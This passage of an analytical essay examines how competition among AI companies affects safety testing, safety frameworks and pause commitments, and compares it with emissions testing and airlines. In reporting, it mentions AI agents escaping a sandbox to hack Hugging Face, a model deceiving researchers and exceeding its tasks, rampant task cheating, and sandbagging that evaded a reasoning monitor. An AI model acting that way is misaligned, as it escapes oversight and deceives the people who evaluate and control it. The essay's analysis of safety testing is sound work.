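| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests): 8 days; AISI: unknown | miclchen | DeepSeek released V4 the same week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR: unknown | None | Claude Fable 5 came out that month |
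| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI: none | ITPro | GPT-6 Astra followed two days later |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI: limited, length unknown | OpenAI | Mythos 5.1 was two days old |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Unknown | None | OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models the same week |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | None | Anthropic sold shares to the public that month |

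The GPT-4 figure covers the whole testing effort, while nearly every later figure covers only the time one outside group had access to the model, so the table does not show that testing fell from six months to one week.

Comparing the same tester and company over time is fairer, and the trends differ. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days to 7, 15 and 21, then fell to 14, so its longest known period came after the *Financial Times* report. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from 7 days to 8, then to 3 working days, then to none for Mythos 5.1. Excluding AISI may have had little to do with speed, since Anthropic let American testers in, and the decision prompted fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

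Almost all of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for AI developers treats as an appropriate minimum for most kinds of serious risk. GPT-5 came closest. METR first received a version exactly four weeks before release, though it actively worked on the evaluation for only three of them.

### Safety documents that came late

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes the tests and their results. Until the card appears, nobody outside the company can check whether the testing was hurried, though a late card does not prove that it was.

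Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later. The public was already using the model by then, so people were exposed to any risks it posed before the card came out.

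xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous abilities. xAI published a card in August. Hendrycks's answer addressed whether the tests had taken place but not why the results were missing.

OpenAI's record was also uneven. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, six weeks after its public launch, and OpenAI published the system card that August. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. By then critics were accusing it of publishing its safety reports late, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said no law required companies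 to tell the public what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush."

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on the day of release. Six days later it added a statement that testers' not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable, and on 22 September it corrected the results of a misconfigured health test. Prompt publication is an improvement, but the first version explained the limits of the evidence less well.

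### Models that companies held back

If competition always forced companies to release what they had, nobody would withhold a strong model. In 2026 both leading companies did.

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone that month, although AISI's results suggested it was almost as capable of cyberattacks, and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an interview quoted by Transformer that Anthropic's warnings were "fear-based marketing". Anthropic may also have lost few sales by holding back, as it was already struggling to meet demand for Claude. Neither point shows that Anthropic invented the danger, but a company loses less by restricting a model if it gains publicity from doing so and is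 short of capacity.

Anthropic was more cautious about releasing Mythos Preview to customers than about letting its own staff use it. Before wider internal use, it ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that this was too short to test the model much on the long, networked tasks it was worried about. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Testing before internal use matters most for preventing a takeover that begins inside a company, yet these 24 hours are the shortest testing period on record.

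In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some kinds of training on its newest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

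The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic had not joined the pause, saying its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping".

This pause shows that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks without losing its place, because Astra still matched Anthropic's best model when it came out. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI charged the same price as Anthropic and called the model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". The pause is weaker evidence about why companies slow down, because OpenAI had several possible reasons. It had just had a serious accident, and its own safety policy required stronger protection for a model this capable. Just over a week before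 the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had also threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks it was given, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

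Shelving the model was a limited sacrifice, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. That month OpenAI also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Companies can say this to reassure regulators, but the shelved model makes the claim credible.

### Other explanations for short tests

Automation could shorten testing without weakening it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked its behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At ten minutes per task, one person would need about five years of full-time work to review them all. But automation cannot speed up some tests, such as the laboratory studies OpenAI still uses to check how much its models add to biological risk, because these rely on human participants, who do experiments no faster than they did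 in 2023.

The steps between models may also have become smaller. AiNews reported in April 2025 that OpenAI said its updates were becoming more frequent and relied less on major new training runs. A company that improves its model slightly every two months does not need to test each version for six months. METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, so it mainly had to confirm that the new model was a small improvement. GPT-5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. For the new model, the figure was 2 hours 42 minutes. On this view, the relevant measure is the year's total testing, which was 57 days for METR's work on OpenAI's four releases in 2025.

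GPT-6 Astra was tested only briefly, and AISI did not have time to finish its tests, even though the model was a large step up from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, an ability that would help it hide its intentions. Sol could solve problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra, released ten weeks later, could solve problems that take 30.9 minutes, though AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

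The number of days also doesn't show how much testing got done. METR nominally had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November and a second on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. A larger team would have done more in that time, and a team with deeper access might have needed less of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers who can examine a model's internal workings find weaknesses more effectively than those who can only send it questions. It also notes that longer access takes up the company's staff and can interfere with its release schedule, which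 is a drawback even without a rival.

Spending on safety can rise while testing periods stay short, so counting only the days before release can miss some safety measures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required automatic monitoring of all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It also began to require an alignment test before staff could use a new model.

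A log for each release would help to separate the effects of automation and market pressure on testing time. It would need to record when the company finished the model, which tests it planned, ran and dropped, how many hours staff spent on them, and every change to the launch date with the reason. If automation explains the shorter periods, the number of completed tests should not fall. If market pressure explains them, there should be dropped tests, and more of them when a rival has just released a model or is about to.

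Since February 2025, every model in the table with a known testing time came out within about two months of a rival's, so the public record contains no quiet periods to compare with busy ones. The best available evidence is therefore about particular tests that companies skipped or left unfinished, such as the fine-tuning of OpenAI's newer models and Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6. These cases are hard to explain by automation and fit the claim that companies were in a hurry, but they do not show that a rival was the cause.

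### Whether a shorter test has let harm through

The oldest case that people cite is the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 to win search users from Google. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a month before OpenAI released that model. In long conversations the chatbot threatened users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. The harm was embarrassing and easy to reverse, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations about ten days after the launch. OpenAI had by then been testing GPT-4 for about six months, so a long test of the underlying model did not prevent a bad product.

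The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 have sued OpenAI, alleging that it compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch before Google and that the model encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if OpenAI did rush the tests, it is uncertain whether this contributed to his death. Staff had described the shortened tests as checks for catastrophic risks, which would not necessarily have covered conversations about self-harm. The model had also been in public use for 11 months by the time he died, so OpenAI had other chances to find any fault.

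The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a longer test would not have prevented it. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which models used tools. It also said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have stopped the attack. OpenAI did not attribute the gap in monitoring to competition, though a company in a hurry might well neglect its test environments.

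No public evidence links a serious harm to a company shortening its testing because of a rival. This is weak reassurance, because current tests would miss the faults that matter most for takeover even with more time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result was almost meaningless. The model could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, but said it would worry more if later models behaved much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

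OpenAI reported that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to study companies' internal incidents and whether their own AI agents could get away with serious harm. That work needs access to a company's internal systems long before release, so testing a finished model for a week cannot replace it.

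## What company policies and staff say about competitors

Release records show how long a company tested a model, but rarely why it stopped when it did. Companies and their staff sometimes give reasons, most formally in safety frameworks. In these documents, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what it will do before it builds or sells a model that has them. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them had reserved some right to take competitors' behaviour into account.

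### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The promise was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. As the research group GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

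The pledge always allowed exceptions, and these became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the American government to regulate.

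Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they ended. Such ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.
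- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Cost and feasibility.** One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels by itself. RAND described the strictest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from the national security community.

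In the policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately cannot reach a result they would all prefer. The total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

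Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the clearest written evidence for the claim that rivalry reduces safety effort, because the company named its competitors' expected behaviour as a reason. However, a monopoly would also have struggled with unclear tests and RAND's strictest standard, although it would have lost less by waiting for better tests. The promise concerned future models, and Anthropic kept its existing protections. It had applied its third level of safeguards since May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and it says it will maintain them whatever others do. Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

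The policy now contains two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most on AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends that developers across the industry also make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously, and allow for the possibility that the AI has manipulated the evidence. That recommendation deals most directly with takeover, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its rivals don't.

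### When Anthropic has to wait for its own safeguards

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers three situations involving competitors. In two of them, the commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test requires a real acceleration. AI tools that only keep progress steady as other sources of progress weaken would not meet it.

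| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
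| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one lacks strong safeguards, which is the situation that people who worry about a company race usually describe. Leads among the top companies have lasted about one release, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. The second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor is careful.

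The first two commitments resemble the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but companies in that model eventually see what their rivals have done. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. The commitments would therefore be more useful if outside inspectors could report on every company's safeguards.

Anthropic may also pause when the appendix does not require it. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic (2026) said explicitly that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario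 Amodei, called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic seems to have used its freedom to pause, nine months after warning that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible because a delay of weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause.

The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to justify its decisions by pointing to its rivals. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the board and the company's independent trust must both approve the published risk report. Normally the chief executive and the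 officer in charge of the policy decide. The board can still change the policy after consulting the trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, contained nothing about competitors' safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the April 2025 version had stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out a line in which OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

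The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits this considerably. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that a competitor has released a system with dangerous abilities and weaker protection. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if all of these conditions hold:

- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
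- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The clause covers AI that can improve itself as well as biological and cyber risks, so it is also relevant to AI takeover.

Under a less conspicuous passage, to which these conditions do not apply, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement. OpenAI's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove this power and evaluate the risks of using a model internally before widespread internal use begins.

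The 2025 framework still seems to be in force, though OpenAI is replacing it. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the old framework to place GPT-6 Astra in its highest danger category for cyberattacks. Astra was the first model to reach that level, and in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model did. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version or invoked the clause on competitors.

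There is also a dispute about who does the assessments. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Google DeepMind has softened its wording about competitors. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) says instead that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

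Competitors still affect Google's decisions about individual models. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar public models have few safeguards against misuse. It may also judge a model's protection against theft adequate because comparable models are protected to the same level. But for models that could automate AI research, Google does not list competitors among the factors for judging safeguards on how people use the model. Its framework requires those safeguards for public release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

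Williams and colleagues explain that under Meta's 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a disaster scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, the rule could let a model avoid that label because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one, though Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies it in practice. Meta also weighs benefits when it decides how to release models below the critical level. If this led it to release a model with light safeguards, other companies could use that model to justify weakening their own safeguards.

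xAI had a framework in October 2025, but it was not one of the six companies that Williams and colleagues found comparing themselves with rivals. This says little about how careful xAI was, since it had released Grok 4 without any published safety document that summer.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

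OpenAI can follow both the Charter and the 2025 framework, since the Charter calls for it to stop competing when a careful rival is close to success, and the framework allows it to loosen safeguards after a careless rival's release. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor is careful enough and close enough, and it has not said publicly that any competitor qualifies. The most likely to qualify is Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for the same customers and investors. Helping Anthropic would mean giving up revenue that OpenAI needs to pay for its data centres.

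### Whether a careless rival justifies less care

The argument for these clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. If criminals can get help with a biological weapon from one company's unguarded model, another company's expensive safeguards may protect few people. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it accurately.

To loosen its safeguards safely in response to a competitor, a company would have to know that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them, even though it had full access to the model. Outsiders know much less. They also cannot see all of a competitor's safeguards, since companies keep some secret and others leave no visible signs. A company that overestimates the danger of a rival's model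 or underestimates the rival's safeguards will think it can safely loosen its own.

Even with perfect information, the total risk may rise. Some harms increase with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, so a second careless model harms more people. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either alone.

The argument fits takeover even less well, because a misaligned model could take control even if no one chose it over a competitor's. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of taking control, and a company can cut the chance for its own model from 10% to 1%. If the two chances are independent, the combined risk falls from 19% to about 11%. The rival's carelessness makes the company's own care less valuable, but not redundant. If the rival's model had a 90% chance of taking control, the same effort would reduce the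 combined risk only from 91% to about 90%. Google's distinction between misuse and automated research is consistent with this reasoning, although the company does not explain it in these terms.

Safety standards could also decline over time. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden decline, in which one company's defection leads several others to lower their safeguards at once, and a gradual one, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed. If each company in turn accepts 5% more risk than the one before, the risk is 63% higher after ten steps. OpenAI's third condition would prevent such a decline if every company adopted it, because none could go below the least careful company, though that company would still set the minimum for everyone.

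Other industries rarely let a company justify a risk by pointing out that others already take it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biology laboratories sometimes reason this way about a virus that many others already study, but they work under strict supervision. Legislators are starting to refer to AI companies' safety frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, so loopholes that companies write for themselves may end up in law.

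Anthropic's case for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is that a careful company has to stay near the frontier to do useful safety research and influence others. This argument does not depend on the claim that criminals will use another model. An Anthropic employee, speaking personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

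In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz replied that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The employee is right about the text, since even the 2023 version had an exit clause, but it covered only an emergency involving a clearly bad actor. Readers could reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause if it faced only ordinary competition. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but still preferred that Anthropic be honest about what it could do alone.

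Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends partly on how rivals react. Anthropic's argument assumes that they continue at much the same speed. In Gan's model they slow down a little, so a lone pause still lowers the risk, though the company that pauses loses a great deal. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race, and Anthropic is itself the judge of how careful it is.

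OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, and Anthropic paused some of its own soon afterwards, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This is the one partial test so far of whether a company's pause leads others to follow. Anthropic may not have paused because OpenAI did, since agents in test environments had been acting without permission on the internet, which was reason enough to stop. But the case does show that a competitor does not always use a rival's pause to race ahead.

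### What executives admit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) calls the danger that commercial competition will drive a race to the bottom "very real", but thinks Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practice. For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

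This is plausible, and it would be a way for competition to improve safety. But only Amodei's recollection supports it, and the essay does not name the practices or the companies. It would also work best for practices that job candidates can see and value, which might not include a company's unpublished tests for deception in its internal models.

Amodei also admits that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by leading, although it has more influence when it leads. This counts against the company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is running two races and encouraging others to join both. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the acceleration. His objection is strong if Anthropic's example could work nearly as well from slightly further back.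 Amodei says only that it would work less powerfully and doesn't estimate how much less.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not do so safely. By contrast, Anthropic's policy justifies dropping the pledge to pause by pointing to other developers in general. An agreement among American companies would address much of the policy's concern but little of Amodei's, so it matters which reason drives the company's decisions.

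Executives have reasons to emphasise pressure from rivals, because it excuses decisions they might have made anyway and supports calls for rules that bind competitors. The blogger Rod Trent suspects the second motive. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and describes the company's call for slower progress as a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies. A commercial motive would not make the warnings false, but it is a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Amodei's admission that leading speeds up the field.

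Executives may explain a specific failure without mentioning competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so nobody was monitoring it. That may be the whole explanation, but it is also less embarrassing than saying that monitoring would have slowed the company down.

Statements to investors are more constrained, since a company can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore a good source for facts about the company's incentives, such as the terms on which it buys computing power. It is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is, because lawyers include remote risks to protect the company from later claims, and because investors want to know what could hurt the company, which is not always what could hurt everyone else. OpenAI has no comparable prospectus because it has not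 yet listed its shares.

### What people who resigned have said

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people until May 2024. On leaving, Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike was in a position to know how the company divided its resources between safety research and products, which is the choice at issue here. But Leike did not blame any particular rival, and joined Anthropic later that month. Leike may have moved because Anthropic really was more careful, but as an employee also had an interest in Anthropic looking more careful than OpenAI.

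Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger was staying at the company, which shows that some staff keep working on a technology they consider extremely dangerous. Competition could explain this, since they may think that others would build it anyway, but they may also believe that they can make it safe, or enjoy the work and the pay.

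David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the month before, which supports the reply. Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because his job would have involved seeing how test results became public documents. But a broken culture could have many causes, and the word alone does not show whether the problem was fear of competitors or bad management.

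All these accounts come from a small, unrepresentative group. People who resign in protest are more worried than average, and journalists pay more attention to them than to people who leave for ordinary reasons. Staff who remain have the opposite bias, since many own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. Some may also fear the consequences of speaking out. Anthropic now promises not to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and it lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. These protections make staff more likely to raise concerns, but those who own shares still have a financial reason to stay quiet.

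An anonymous survey of current staff would be better evidence than any single resignation. To be useful, it would have to ask which tests the company dropped, who decided to drop them, and whether a rival's release came up in the discussion. Staff at nearly any company with rivals would say yes if asked only whether they feel competitive pressure.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave staff different advice in an October 2026 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He does not work for these companies, so he has no salary or shares there to protect, but he also sees less of their internal work. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI and could benefit if staff who prioritize safety left.

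Staff who consider this advice face much the same choice as a company that considers pausing alone. If one careful researcher leaves, the company can hire someone less careful, and the researcher loses any influence over its decisions. If many leave at once, the company may find it harder to build its next model and to persuade customers that it is safe, but the outside world would also lose the people most likely to notice and report a skipped test.

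## Competition and safety in cars, aviation and banking

Economists have measured how competition affects safety in some older industries by comparing businesses that face more and less competition. One garage may have five competitors within two blocks while another has none, and American states opened their banking markets to out-of-state banks in different years. These comparisons are a rough substitute for a direct test on AI companies, because nobody can observe the same AI company with and without its rivals.

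### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a testing station cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and the station could also lose the owner's repair work.

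The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase those codes beforehand. Some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has driven a fair distance. The state accepts two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, so cheating is much harder with the later ones.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They could not see fraud directly, so they checked whether a station passed more cars than expected for the cars' age, mileage, make, model and neighbourhood, and whether the excess grew with the number of other stations within 0.2 miles.

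| Stations or cars | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |

Stations passed 93% of cars, so the main estimate means that a station with one more rival passed a little over 1% of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

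Newer cars do not pass more often at stations in crowded areas, though they should if the cars there were better kept. The effect appears only where cheating is easy, which is the best evidence in the study that cheating explains it. The results for luxury cars also fit this explanation, because their owners are less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues expected competition to have no effect on stations that test only their own fleets, such as a police department's, because these stations have no customers to lose. But these stations' pass rates fell as the number of nearby stations rose, and by far more than other stations' rates increased. Fleets in crowded areas probably differ in some way that the analysis misses. Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their figures support this only in very crowded areas. A new station with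 no rivals was stricter than an established one, and became more lenient only with more than four rivals nearby.

Without nearby rivals, stations would have failed about 39,000 more cars over the four years. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Even 20% would be about 490,000 cars in this sample, so rivals within two blocks explain only a small part of the cheating. However, the 39,000 figure leaves out rivals further away, and the first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove rivals caused the cheating, because stations choose where to open.

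Companies do not always respond to rivals in this way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only if they faced competition. This is compatible with the finding about garages. Customers who disapprove of a company's conduct can punish it more easily when they can go elsewhere, but drivers have no reason to punish a garage for passing a dirty car, and the other people who breathe the exhaust are not its customers.

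### Airline profits and accidents

Airline passengers, unlike those drivers, want the safety check done properly, but they cannot see whether it was. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Rose, an economist at MIT, explained why this became a worry after the United States deregulated air fares in 1978. Regulated airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service. Once they could cut fares, they might also cut the kinds of quality that passengers do not notice.

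Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profits. Accidents included any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. Rose used each airline's profit margin from the previous year because a crash costs money, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the crash rather than its cause. The analysis also accounted for flight length, experience, foreign routes and Alaskan weather.

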